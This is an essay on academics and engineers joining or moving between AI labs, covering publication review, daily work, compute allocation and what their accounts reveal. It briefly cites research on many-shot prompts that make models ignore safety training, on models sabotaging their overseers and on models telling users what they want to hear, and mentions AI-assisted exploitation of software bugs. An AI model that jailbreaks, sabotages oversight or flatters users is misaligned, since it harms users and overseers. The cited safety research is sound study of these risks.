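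He had more freedom than most of his colleagues. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but, as far as he knew, had never promised not to criticize OpenAI, and as a temporary contractor he had no equity to lose. He wrote that he never wanted to speak for an organization instead of himself, or censor what he said publicly about the main problems he was working on. His one-year leave had become two years, and OpenAI was breaking up his team, Superalignment, but he had been due to return to Texas that summer anyway. He remained open to similar arrangements with AI organizations, as long as he could stay an academic first.

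### Evaluations at Anthropic and tenure in Toronto

David Duvenaud became a professor at the University of Toronto in 2016. Around 2017, he and his colleague Roger Grosse decided to contribute to AI safety. Duvenaud told the podcast AXRP (2025) that this decision gradually led to a sabbatical at Anthropic, which his CV dates from June 2023 to October 2024. He led a team of five that designed and built tests of Anthropic's models. The company needed these tests to meet commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document on the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable.

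A professor with five doctoral students would normally help each find a separate topic, but at Anthropic five people were working on tests the company had already promised to produce. Zellers thought academic careers discouraged this kind of collaboration.

Duvenaud lists four peer-reviewed papers for 2024, compared with two in each of the previous two years. He wrote two of the four with Anthropic colleagues. One describes how a long series of examples in a prompt can get a model to ignore its safety training, and the other examines why models tell users what they want to hear. The remaining two may well come from his work in Toronto, and all three years are far below the eleven papers he lists for 2019, so the counts alone do not show how the move affected him. But they do show that a researcher could spend more than a year at Anthropic and still publish peer-reviewed papers.

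His experience seems to conflict with Yao's remark that researchers no longer write papers about core research. Yao joined Anthropic the month Duvenaud left, so the company is unlikely to have changed much in between. A better explanation is that they did different work. Duvenaud tested models for safety, and companies can publish such tests without showing rivals how to build a better model. Researchers' accounts of whether a lab publishes may therefore depend on which team they joined.

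Duvenaud was the last author on the jailbreaking paper and on a 2024 manuscript about whether models could sabotage the people overseeing them. At universities, advisers are usually listed last. Academics appear to have brought their customs about credit into the company, at least for some published work.

After returning to Toronto, he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that tenure was working as intended because it let him pursue an idea that most people disagreed with and in which he had no particular expertise. He said that his university explicitly encouraged professors to use their freedom to attempt something bigger and stranger. He was explaining the value of tenure, not his reasons for leaving Anthropic, but he had less of this freedom there because his team had to fulfill a company commitment.

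### What professors said as they joined in 2026

Professors who moved in 2026 came from more varied fields than Zellers and Duvenaud. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026) describes Anthropic hiring an economist, a theoretical physicist and a philosopher, and OpenAI recruiting specialists in black holes and string theory. The moves became common enough that Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University, joked that "I'm joining Anthropic" was a new academic catchphrase, according to 爱范儿.

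Researchers who speak publicly when they join a lab tend to explain why they are going. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman told a press conference in July, minutes after receiving the most prestigious award in mathematics, that he would soon start work in OpenAI's safety division. He had not yet started, so he could describe his plans but not what his new colleagues would expect. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind earlier, said she needed the data, computing and budget required for safety research on the most advanced models, according to 爱范儿. Like Zellers, she was describing something her university could not give her.

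Some professors on leave later give up their university posts. In March 2026, Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced that Ben Levinstein, an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Illinois, would leave the university that fall to stay at Anthropic, where he had been working while on leave. In 张's account, Joey Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave to give up their posts too. He describes an ideal cycle in which academics gain technical experience in industry and bring it back to their students. If they do not return, universities lose people who could have told students directly what labs expect.

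For economists, joining a lab can mean working for the company whose effects they study. Tiku reports that three economics professors hired by Google and Anthropic since May would produce research for decision-makers in government and business. Some observers worry that corporate support could distort such work. Exame reports that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu told MIT Technology Review he hoped AI companies did not want economists only to promote their views or amplify the hype.

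An economist could face this pressure even if no one asks her for a false result. Suppose she finds that her company's product is reducing jobs for recent graduates. If a manager suggests checking the finding for another three months, but doesn't ask for this when results are favorable, the company is holding unfavorable results to a stricter standard. She might not notice until she had completed several studies. The economists hired in 2026 may never experience this, but it would be too early to tell in their first few months.

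### The case for declining

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, and Bharat Chandar, an economist at Stanford, decided against working at the labs. They think experts on the most advanced AI will become more powerful, and that this expertise is increasingly concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower". As professors and students leave universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

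Their argument depends on whether people outside the labs can know enough to be useful. Scholars who stay at a university keep their independence, but they have to study models months behind those in the labs or rely on what companies disclose. Someone who joins a lab can see the latest systems but may be unable to describe them. Gonzalez's cycle would solve this problem by bringing people back with recent knowledge, but only if enough of them returned and their contracts let them speak.

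Staying at a university also limits some researchers' work more than others'. A lawyer or labor economist can do valuable work without training a large model, but Zellers thought he would have had to abandon the research he cared about most. He could be right about his career, and Frazier and Chandar could also be right that the public needs independent experts, because what is best for one researcher may be bad for the system as a whole.

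Other academics object to specific terms of a job rather than to working with companies in general. A commenter on Aaronson's 2024 post, signing as Aram, had turned down a consulting agreement because it included a promise not to criticize the company. He thought academics in particular should refuse such promises. A company could resolve this objection by removing the clause.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, goes further and asks people already at frontier AI companies to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, Bengio (2026) describes how he once deceived himself. For a long time he played down colleagues' warnings about AI because he needed to believe that he could continue the work he loved without causing harm. He could no longer believe this after ChatGPT was released.

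Readers can infer less from Aaronson's praise of his colleagues in light of Bengio's confession. People can be sincere about safety and still be wrong about whether their work is safe, particularly if they would otherwise have to give it up. But Bengio deceived himself while he was a university professor, so people can make this kind of mistake without a lab salary. Scholars who decline lab jobs may also be tempted to overestimate the good they can do by staying at a university.

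Duvenaud sees another bias among researchers who stay at universities. He told 80,000 Hours that colleagues who expected AI to soon match human abilities had mostly left for labs, including Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI. He thought many of the machine learning researchers who stayed were too dismissive of that possibility. If he is right, a student who asks professors about lab life will hear disproportionately from people who never found the labs' goals convincing. However, some of the colleagues he calls dismissive may simply disagree with him about AI's prospects.

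### Time in the job and freedom to speak

One might expect researchers to write favorably about a lab when they are new and more critically later, and professors on leave to speak more freely because they have another job to go to. Zellers, Yao and Aaronson wrote at different times and had different amounts to lose, and Aaronson wrote twice.

| Account | Time at the lab | Job to fall back on | Praise | Reservations |
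|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, 2022 | Not yet started | University post | Serious engagement with safety | Possibly hired for show |
| Zellers | Half a year | None mentioned | Resources, teamwork, hard problems | Freedom depends on the product |
| Yao | Just under a year | New post at Google DeepMind | Immediate effect on models | Statements about China; most reasons withheld |
| Aaronson, 2024 | Nearly two years | University post | Sincere colleagues, open argument | Watermarking delayed; incentives uncertain |

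The early accounts are favorable, but so is much of what Yao and Aaronson wrote later. Aaronson thought at least as well of his colleagues after two years as he had before starting, but his account became more detailed. In 2022 he could only report that people at OpenAI seemed to care about safety, and by 2024 he could say what kind of evidence might change their decisions. Unhappy newcomers may also keep quiet until they have left.

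Yao criticized an employer most directly, and he had no university post to return to, so being on leave does not explain his directness. He had already resigned and been hired by another lab. This suggests that a secure next job may protect a writer as well as tenure does, at least in a field where companies compete for staff. He still had a duty to keep Anthropic's information confidential, and he withheld more of his reasons than he gave.

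Aaronson had less to lose than a permanent employee but probably also saw less. He worked mainly from another state, originally planned to spend almost a third of his time on university duties, and did not own shares. These facts lend some support to Schilling's objection that nobody would confide in Aaronson. Duvenaud, by contrast, managed a team inside the company while holding a university post. A professor in that position could learn what managers expect of staff and, because of the university post, could risk describing it within the limits of confidentiality.

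## Accounts of ownership and daily work inside the labs

Zellers, Yao and Aaronson explained why they joined a lab and what they thought of it, but said little about who decided their daily work. *Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025) gives far more detail. Calvin French-Owen, a software engineer who co-founded the startup Segment, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 until June 2025. Willison (2025), in a blog entry of the same title, wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's culture described in such detail anywhere else, so there is little to check the essay against.

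### Starting work without a roadmap

OpenAI had a little over 1,000 employees when French-Owen joined. A year later it had more than 3,000, and about 70% had been there for less time than he had. Most of the people a newcomer might ask about the company's customs were therefore new themselves. Nearly all the leaders were doing very different jobs than they had two or three years earlier.

Early in his time at OpenAI, French-Owen asked about the roadmap for the next quarter and learned that there wasn't one. Projects usually began when one or a few people built something they thought promising, without asking permission, and others joined if it seemed to be going well. Efforts often overlapped. His first project resembled a feature under development for ChatGPT, and three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, existed before the company decided to launch one. Whichever team was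 going to do the work usually made the technical decisions, so the code contained about half a dozen separate libraries for jobs such as managing queues.

The head of Codex told French-Owen to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Researchers preferred to pursue their own ideas, and the usual way to get one to work on a particular problem was to make it too intriguing to resist. Problems that seemed boring or already solved usually attracted nobody. French-Owen thought highly of the research managers who could see how separate efforts might fit into one larger training run, but there were very few of them.

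A doctoral student already knows how to work without a quarterly plan, but she may misjudge how much of a claim she gains by starting a project. Two students in a university group rarely take the same thesis topic. At OpenAI, a newcomer might find someone else building the same tool without either of them having necessarily made a mistake, and it would probably have seemed odd to ask the other person to stop.

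### Slack, documents and secrecy

French-Owen received about ten emails during his time at OpenAI. Everything else went through the messaging service Slack, where executives such as Altman regularly joined discussions. He warned that Slack was very distracting unless people chose their channels and notifications carefully. A newcomer who chose badly might also miss a decision.

Some discussions were closed to most staff. OpenAI had several Slack workspaces with different permissions, and French-Owen could not tell people in any detail what he was working on, but he regularly saw news in the press before the company announced it internally. People can lose their jobs for talking outside approved channels. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and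 that the researchers dispute the allegation.

Anthropic seems to rely more on long documents for this. Drew Bent's list of observations from working there includes a culture of writing and respect for internal dissent. The two probably support each other, since a written proposal gives colleagues something specific to object to and time to think about the objection. A doctoral student who is used to showing an adviser only finished drafts could be at a disadvantage, because her colleagues may make the decision while she waits to complete every experiment before sharing a document. Bent's remark about dissent concerns discussion inside the company, so it does not conflict with Yao's decision to leave over Anthropic's public statements.

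Software agents now take part in these conversations. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that many employees connect their ChatGPT to Slack. People there dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with a task they would gladly do if the coworker asked. Brockman mentioned no rule against such messages. This looks like an unwritten norm at an early stage, and a newcomer trying to be efficient could easily break it.

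### Seven weeks to build Codex

In November 2024 OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent during 2025. By February it had several internal tools, and staff felt pressure to release something. French-Owen came back early from paternity leave to help. A week later two teams merged, somewhat chaotically, into a group of about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing, and a product manager.

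French-Owen and his colleagues went from the first line of code to a public launch in seven weeks. He worked until 11 or midnight most nights, woke with his newborn at 5:30, returned to the office at 7 and worked most weekends. When the group needed more engineers, it asked the managers of the ChatGPT team, and two experienced people joined the next day. The night before the launch, five members stayed up until 4 a.m. getting the software running.

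The seven weeks do not include the earlier prototypes. The work took about six months from the time the goal was set in November, and the group relied on computing infrastructure and training methods that other teams had built. French-Owen said that teams varied greatly in pace and that research had a very different time horizon from product work. A student who hears only about the sprint might conclude that colleagues expect any good idea to become a product in two months.

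His early return from parental leave shows how hard it can be to identify a norm from one person's account. The leave is a written policy, and he does not say that anyone asked him to cut it short. He may have wanted to be there for the launch, which he called one of the highlights of his career. Determining whether a norm influenced him would require knowing what happened to people who stayed home.

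Anthropic's competing product, Claude Code, also began without a plan from management. Boris Cherny built it as a side project in an experimental division that he compares to Bell Labs. So many engineers adopted it that Dario Amodei asked whether Cherny was forcing them to, according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* reports that the company released the tool because its own staff relied on it every day, and that it had no marketing plan or formal launch strategy.

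In this case, colleagues' daily use tested the work, as peer review tests a paper. A doctoral student whose whole department used her tool might reasonably stop improving it after publishing a paper about it. If she did the same at a lab, she could be stopping just as her colleagues began to notice the work.

By June 2026, some proposals no longer came from a person. Cherny told Fortune (2026) that on many mornings he found changes that Claude had proposed, written and tested overnight, based on bug reports, Twitter and Slack. He was describing his own product, and he did not say how many of these changes he accepted. If the practice spreads, owning a piece of work may increasingly mean deciding whether to accept it and answering for it afterward.

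### What surprised a startup founder

French-Owen's background makes him a useful comparison with people who came from universities. He was surprised that OpenAI had no roadmap, that everything ran on Slack, and that outsiders watched the company so closely. If a former professor reports the same surprises, her university background alone cannot explain them. The lack of a roadmap may even have surprised him more than it would a professor, because companies that sell software to other businesses usually plan by the quarter.

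French-Owen was less surprised by how readily OpenAI changed direction, because Segment had also valued dropping a plan when new information made it look wrong. An academic who finds this disorienting may be encountering a habit common among startups that has little to do with AI. The Codex sprint reminded him of Y Combinator, a program for new startups, but he also said he had never seen an organization of any size go from idea to launched product so quickly. Some of the speed Yao noticed was therefore probably unusual even for a startup, though Yao was comparing Anthropic with theoretical physics and French-Owen was describing a product launch at OpenAI.

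He left on good terms and thought he might return, so he had some reason to be generous. Before joining, he had worried about having a boss and being a small part of something large. He had run his own company, so acting without permission may have come more easily to him than to someone in a first job. His remarks about researchers come from working beside them as an engineer.

### One idea, from hunch to release

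The history of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, shows more clearly how a research idea gains support. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and three of the people who built it described its history in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

Brown had worked on programs that play poker. He knew that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, took about 30 seconds per move and played noticeably worse than top humans if it had to move at once. ChatGPT answered almost immediately, and he joined OpenAI wanting to find out whether a language model would also improve if it had longer to work on a problem. Lightman recalled that their early meetings were all about this question.

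Several people wanted a model to notice its own mistakes and try another approach. They tried different methods and discussed at length how to produce this behavior. Eventually they decided to let the model think for longer, at least as a simple baseline for judging whether more elaborate methods were worthwhile. The model began to correct itself without a special technique.

A doctoral student's habits could mislead her here. For a thesis, a baseline that matches her method is usually bad news, and she might spend months looking for a test on which her method wins. At OpenAI, the baseline's success was the reason to continue. Brown valued the baseline because it was simple and could be scaled up.

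Lightman had more to give up, because he had spent most of two and a half years trying to improve models' mathematics, partly by building specialized systems. He had also doubted that this kind of model would ever go back and correct itself. He changed his mind after the new model scored higher than all the specialized systems and he read its working, where it had stopped, written that something was wrong and started again. That was enough for him to commit to the approach, though a reviewer would have wanted to know which of the many training changes had made the difference.

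The idea then needed years of investment and a lot of engineering. Brown said that much of the research had failed but that OpenAI's leaders kept paying for it. Lightman thought academics who joined OpenAI used to be surprised by how many of the problems were engineering problems. A student who sees engineering as support for the real research might leave it to others and end up contributing little to the result.

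With success, the reasoning team also grew from about a dozen people to more than 300, according to Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025). Bent noticed that efforts at Anthropic can similarly go quickly from having too few people to too many. Someone who began a project almost alone may then have to explain it to new arrivals every week, and may find that others have taken over the parts she liked best.

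OpenAI credits 21 people as "foundational contributors" to o1's reasoning research and lists them alphabetically by first name, which puts Brown seventeenth. Separate lists name seven leaders and a larger group of core contributors. A hiring committee used to looking for a first author could not tell from these lists who had proposed the idea. OpenAI also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Brown did not remember the decision being contentious.

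Akkaya joined the robotics team because she thought robots were the way to general intelligence. That bet failed, and she later moved to language models. Bent also lists changing roles as a feature of life at Anthropic. Akkaya could join another team and receive credit for its success, whereas a doctoral student whose topic fails in the fourth year may have to start again. However, all three speakers were talking to a firm that had invested in OpenAI about a project that had just succeeded. People whose proposals failed are less likely to be invited to speak.

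### A safety researcher's first year at Anthropic

Fabien Roger left Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, for one of Anthropic's safety teams. Before starting, he promised to reconsider the move early the following year and to publish his views. He postponed the review by some months because he was in the middle of projects. Because he promised to publish before he knew whether he would be happy, he is less likely than most reviewers to have written only because he had something to praise or complain about. One reader still worried that his idea of good research would drift toward Anthropic's, and another worried that owning its shares would affect his judgment.

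He judged his output over the year relatively low, largely because he had not found projects with good enough core ideas. He now considered an interesting and workable core idea the main predictor of success in research. A researcher who has a lab's colleagues, data and computing time can still discover after several months that her project was not worth doing. A doctoral student may be slow to abandon such a project because she expects an adviser to step in.

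Roger had underestimated the value of internal data, such as records of how hundreds of employees used coding agents. He thought private access to the newest models mattered less for the safety research he cared about, provided that freely available models stayed fairly close behind. His account weakens one of Frazier and Chandar's reasons for thinking that outsiders are at a disadvantage, their lack of access to the newest models, but adds another, their lack of access to internal data.

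Roger had also expected Anthropic to make experiments easier to run, but it hardly did for his own projects, though he cautioned that his colleagues' experience differed. He was comparing Anthropic with a well-funded nonprofit, while Zellers was comparing OpenAI with universities that had much less to spend. Some of what academics admire about labs may therefore come from having enough money, which other kinds of organization can have too.

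Working inside the company did teach him about practical obstacles. Before he joined, he had never heard of zero data retention, an arrangement under which a company does not keep a customer's data. He also came to understand better why Anthropic's leaders disagreed with him. He thought that outsiders could learn such things by talking regularly with lab employees, but that confidentiality made these conversations harder and so less frequent.

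Roger decided to stay at Anthropic for now and work more closely with two former colleagues at Redwood, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, because he thought they would help him choose better projects. He already knew whom to ask, but a new graduate who needed the same help would have to find out which of several thousand colleagues had good judgment about her kind of problem.

### Who gets direction and computing time

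Freedom to start work helps people less when they do not know what to start or whom to persuade. French-Owen said that nobody on the Codex team needed much direction, but he also thought the launch would have failed without such a senior team. If good research managers are as scarce as he believed, a junior researcher could easily spend months on something that nobody wants. He also thought the best ideas tended to win at OpenAI, though having helped launch a successful product there may have influenced his view.

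Access to computing power also limits this freedom, though his examples mostly don't show it. An engineer can write a prototype without permission because it takes little more than her time, but an experiment on a large model needs chips. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to senior executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report that drew on ten current and former employees. Several people close to the company said those working on anything other than language models often received no credits, or too few to test their ideas. One former senior employee described feeling like a "second-class citizen", and another person said work outside the central teams had become "increasingly political".

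Good connections did not always get researchers the resources they wanted. Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about thirty employees by Core Memory's account, and the credits for o1 list him as its overall leader. He later wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to him told the Financial Times that the leadership refused his requests for staff and computing power, and that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought the existing approach was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026. His case suggests that support from the people who allocate chips may matter more than a researcher's reputation.

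Tworek gave other reasons why researchers avoid risk. He told The Decoder that teams' fixed responsibilities made it hard to work across them, and that very high pay discouraged people from endangering their jobs. French-Owen had found teams unusually fluid only months earlier. Both may be right, since it is easier to borrow two engineers for a launch the company wants than to assemble researchers for an idea its leaders doubt.

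OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, denied that the company had turned away from basic research, saying that long-term research still received most of its computing power and investment and included hundreds of projects proposed by researchers themselves. Outsiders cannot check this claim, which also depends on whether "long-term research" includes work on the next language model. A three-person team did start a successful project in 2025 to build a model that could write proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a two-month final sprint that used other teams' infrastructure. But the project extended the company's main line of research, so it does not address the complaints of people working outside that line.

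Managers have planned more since French-Owen arrived. He noted that OpenAI had a roadmap by the time he left and was hiring more of its senior leaders from outside. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) describes Chen ranking about 300 projects in a research organization of 500 people. Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* reports that in March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff not to be "distracted by side quests" and said that Altman and Chen were identifying lower-priority work.

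This planning addresses the complaint that staff have no direction, but it can make things worse for those whose work ranks low. It could also stop useful projects early. Claude Code, one of Anthropic's biggest successes, began as a side project, and Simo called Anthropic's recent gains a "wake-up call". OpenAI has repeatedly changed the priority of its robotics research. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* reports that the company wound down its robotics work in 2020, rebuilt it in 2024 and has now dissolved the separate team and divided its members between research and product groups. OpenAI says the change will speed up progress in robotics.

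## Accounts by researchers who moved from one lab to another

Among published accounts of lab life, those of moves between labs come closest to a controlled comparison. Moving from a university to a lab usually changes the kind of work as well as the employer, but someone who moves between labs often keeps the same research topic. If an expert on attacking AI models struggles to publish at one company and publishes easily at the next, her training and field can't explain the difference. Stern used the same logic when he compared offers from several firms to the same biologist.

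### What changes besides the employer

A researcher may join one lab as a new graduate and the next as a well-known scientist whom several companies want. Her new colleagues may give her more freedom because of her reputation, and she may assume they treat everyone this way.

Researchers' accounts also depend on when they worked at a lab. By January 2026, the industry was publishing less openly, which was slowing the spread of ideas, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. Someone who joined a lab when it was open in 2018 and left after it had become secretive in 2025 might blame her employer for a change that happened across the industry. Individual labs change as well. Fortune (2026) described a difficult year at Google DeepMind, which had missed three release deadlines for one model, lost prominent researchers and fought with its staff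 over defense contracts. People who left DeepMind in 2024 may have worked under quite different expectations from those who left in the summer of 2026.

Pay can also affect how researchers compare their old and new labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some labs offer recruits equity that can make early employees billionaires. A researcher who has just accepted shares in her new employer has a financial reason to speak well of it.

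People also tend to leave when things are going badly. Economists who study job training face a similar problem, because workers often enroll just after their earnings have dropped, and some of their later recovery would have happened without the training. Two people told Love, Mascarenhas and Metz (*Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic*) that in June 2026, shortly before Noam Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI, Google took computing power from one of his projects and gave it to a team in London. They said the company wanted its teams to collaborate more. If Shazeer had compared the two labs that week, he might have judged Google more harshly than if he had considered his whole two years back there.

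Accounts from people who moved in opposite directions would help with this problem. If people who moved between Google DeepMind and Anthropic preferred their new employer whichever way they went, they might simply be relieved to have left the old one. If both groups found it easier to publish at Anthropic, a difference between the companies would be a more likely cause. But few people move from Anthropic to DeepMind. DeepMind's staff leave for Anthropic nearly 11 times as often as Anthropic's leave for DeepMind, according to figures from the venture fund SignalFire in The Insider's *Из Google в Anthropic переходят еще два ключевых исследователя ИИ*. Yao did move from Anthropic to DeepMind, but he wrote his account in the week between the two jobs, before he could compare them.

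Employers can influence what movers publish. Some of Google DeepMind's British staff signed contracts that forbid them from ever criticizing the company, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Even without such a clause, writers may show employers their drafts before publishing. Carlsmith (2025) disclosed in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had shared his post with communications staff at both organizations, though he said he was speaking only for himself. He was leaving a grant-maker, not another lab, but researchers who change labs may also share drafts without disclosing it.

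### Why Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind

Nicholas Carlini studies adversarial machine learning, or how people can make AI systems misbehave. At Berkeley, he and the professor David Wagner tricked image recognition systems into mistaking photographs of cats for guacamole. He joined Google Brain in 2018 after finishing his doctorate, and he considered it by far the best place to do open research on the problems he cared about. Seven years later, he explained in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) why he was leaving for Anthropic. The post is a much shorter version of a document he had sent to his colleagues.

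Carlini said DeepMind's leaders did not share two of his beliefs about publication. The first was that research on the security and flaws of machine learning should be open by default, because the field has much to learn in little time and researchers need to learn from one another. The second was that scientific papers should be written for scientists, without the exaggeration of a press release or the hedging of a legal document. A company could let him publish everything and still act against the second belief by making him soften his conclusions.

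He found that getting papers approved became considerably harder over several years. Outsiders might not have noticed, because he was still publishing. He said he had managed this only through his willingness to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say." Paper counts like those in the Census-linked study would not show how much work each approval took.

Carlini's account also suggests that the rules did not apply equally to everyone. He does not say what happened when he went against them, but he kept his job and praised his immediate managers for supporting him in every way they could. Perhaps colleagues tolerated this from a well-known researcher but would not have from a new one. A graduate who inferred from his publication list that DeepMind let security researchers publish freely could have chosen the wrong employer.

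Carlini gave his Google colleagues specific complaints and suggestions for improving the process, but he saw no compelling public interest in publishing them. His post therefore doesn't identify any paper that DeepMind blocked or changed, so readers cannot judge whether a particular decision was unreasonable. They learn only that Carlini, after dealing with the process for years, thought it was preventing his most important work.

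In a sense, Carlini had already changed employers once without leaving his job, when Brain and DeepMind merged in 2023. He put the merger first among the changes that had made him lose confidence. Comparing his years before and after it may have an advantage over comparing Google with Anthropic, because he kept his topic and some of his colleagues, but it would not isolate the merger's effect. The merger came only months after the release of ChatGPT, when Google had new commercial reasons for secrecy, so Brain might have tightened its rules even if it had stayed separate.

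### Twenty hours of questions before joining Anthropic

Carlini spent several months choosing between Anthropic and a new security nonprofit, for which he had potential funders and had worked out much of the logistics. He briefly considered a university post as well. He chose Anthropic mainly because he wanted to influence the design of leading models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising other people on theirs. And he could leave a company after two months without harming anyone else, whereas a nonprofit or a university would have required a commitment of at least two or three years.

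Before accepting, Carlini spent well over twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from its co-founders to junior researchers. He was trying to learn one of the lab's norms in advance, whereas most newcomers learn them after they start. Junior staff were especially useful sources, because leaders may sincerely promise freedom to publish without knowing how long approval takes for someone with less influence. Everyone he spoke to seemed to share his interest in improving safety across the field. They may also have wanted to recruit him, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a record of which papers Anthropic had approved or refused.

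He thought Anthropic divided its work roughly as he would. The company did not consider training the best models or designing products to be research, and did not publish that work. It treated safety as research that all companies needed, and published it. He accepted that even within security, some staff should apply known methods to products instead of writing papers. This division matches Yao's and Duvenaud's experiences at Anthropic.

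Carlini admitted in a note that he had received some special treatment and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. His terms show what Anthropic would offer one sought-after security researcher, and a new graduate may not get them.

He committed to only one year because he thought the future was changing too fast to promise more. He planned to reconsider sooner or later whether a frontier lab was the right place for him, particularly if human-level AI began to look close. He did not fully trust Anthropic, and advised readers never to trust a company completely. In his view, a company's behavior depends on what its people want and on what its processes make easy or hard, because the company itself does not want anything. By that reasoning, he learned more about the people than about the processes from his twenty hours of conversations.

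### Publication review at Google DeepMind

Less than four weeks after Carlini's post, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication review. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months, as *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) also reports. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that the delay applied to material the company considered strategic.

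The scientists described other papers that DeepMind held back. Some showed Google's models performing worse than rivals' models, and others exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers withheld the work on OpenAI's models to avoid seeming hostile. Both restrictions could cause trouble for a security researcher, because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others. A paper about it might embarrass Google, offend a competitor, or both.

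DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with other scientists and was balancing this against its competitive interests. It acknowledged that the policy had changed, so the general claim that the process became stricter is fairly secure. It is still unclear how many papers the company delayed or blocked, and why.

All these articles draw on the same Financial Times story, so they do not confirm one another. The story does not clearly confirm Carlini's account either, because none of the articles names the former scientists and he could have been one of them. But the scientists gave details that he had left out, and the obstacles they described closely match his complaint.

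A six-month wait to publish may do more damage in AI than in slower fields. Yao was astonished by how much changed at Anthropic in a year. If a researcher finds a flaw in a current model and has to wait six months, the model may be obsolete by the time her paper appears. A doctoral student on an internship could be applying for jobs before anyone outside the company can read her best work. One scientist told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing was a "career killer", and some said the restrictions were a direct reason for leaving.

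Researchers who find a security flaw customarily warn the maker and allow time for a repair before publishing, because attackers could use the paper to exploit the flaw. That is a good reason to delay some security papers, but it would not justify blocking a paper merely because it showed Gemini losing to a competitor on an ordinary test.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, whose company Iris.ai makes software for scientists, told The Next Web that a project as important as AlphaFold would be less likely to be released so freely under the new rules. But the scientists mostly complained about restrictions on language-model research, and AlphaFold is not a language model. A current DeepMind researcher gave a more fitting example, saying that the company would not publish the transformer paper today. A manager trying to protect Gemini would have an obvious reason to keep a successor to that design secret.

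### Carlini after the promised year

Carlini was still at Anthropic after the year ended. In April 2026, Wilson and Gray interviewed him in *Feature Interview* (2026) about his work there on finding software flaws with AI. He had said he could leave within months if the job was terrible, so his staying suggests that Anthropic did not badly disappoint him. But it does not show that the company kept every promise about publication, and he may also have stayed because it gave him early access to models that were unusually good at his kind of work.

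Carlini's public writing, which Willison has kept in a dated list, provides another check. In a November 2025 essay, Carlini asked whether large language models were worth it and described how criminals could use them to search every file on a victim's computer and write a blackmail letter tailored to that person. In March 2026, four days after the anniversary of his announcement, he published *How to win a best paper award* (Carlini, 2026), in which he gave advice on doing important research but attributed such awards mostly to luck. He clearly kept some freedom to write under his own name about the dangers of the technology his employer sells.

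Anthropic also publishes security research on its own website, where *Frontier Red Team* lists work on verifying software and on the spread of advanced hacking abilities to GLM-5.3, a model from another company. These publications support Carlini's expectation that Anthropic would treat security as research to share. But Anthropic chooses what to put on its website, so readers can't tell from the list which results the company held back or whether managers softened any conclusions.

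Carlini disagreed openly inside the company. In early March 2026 he showed about 700 security researchers how he had used Anthropic's AI to find and exploit serious bugs in Linux and in the web-publishing software Ghost. According to the Hindustan Times article *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*, he wrote to colleagues two days later that he did not think Anthropic should release its new model, Mythos, yet. In April, Anthropic gave the model only to a restricted group of partners. His note may have influenced that decision, or the company may already have been planning it.

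In June the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Anthropic sent Carlini to Washington with a team that argued for releasing Fable. He may not have changed his mind, since Fable's safeguards were meant to address the kind of danger he had warned about. The company was evidently willing to let someone who had opposed an early release represent it to the government. But his presence may have been useful because he was known as the field's "professional skeptic". Anthropic might respond differently to a critical note from a less prominent employee.

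### Evidence to act on and evidence to check

When a researcher praises a lab's rigor, it helps to ask which kind they mean, because staff who test ideas carefully before acting on them may still publish claims that outside scientists cannot check.

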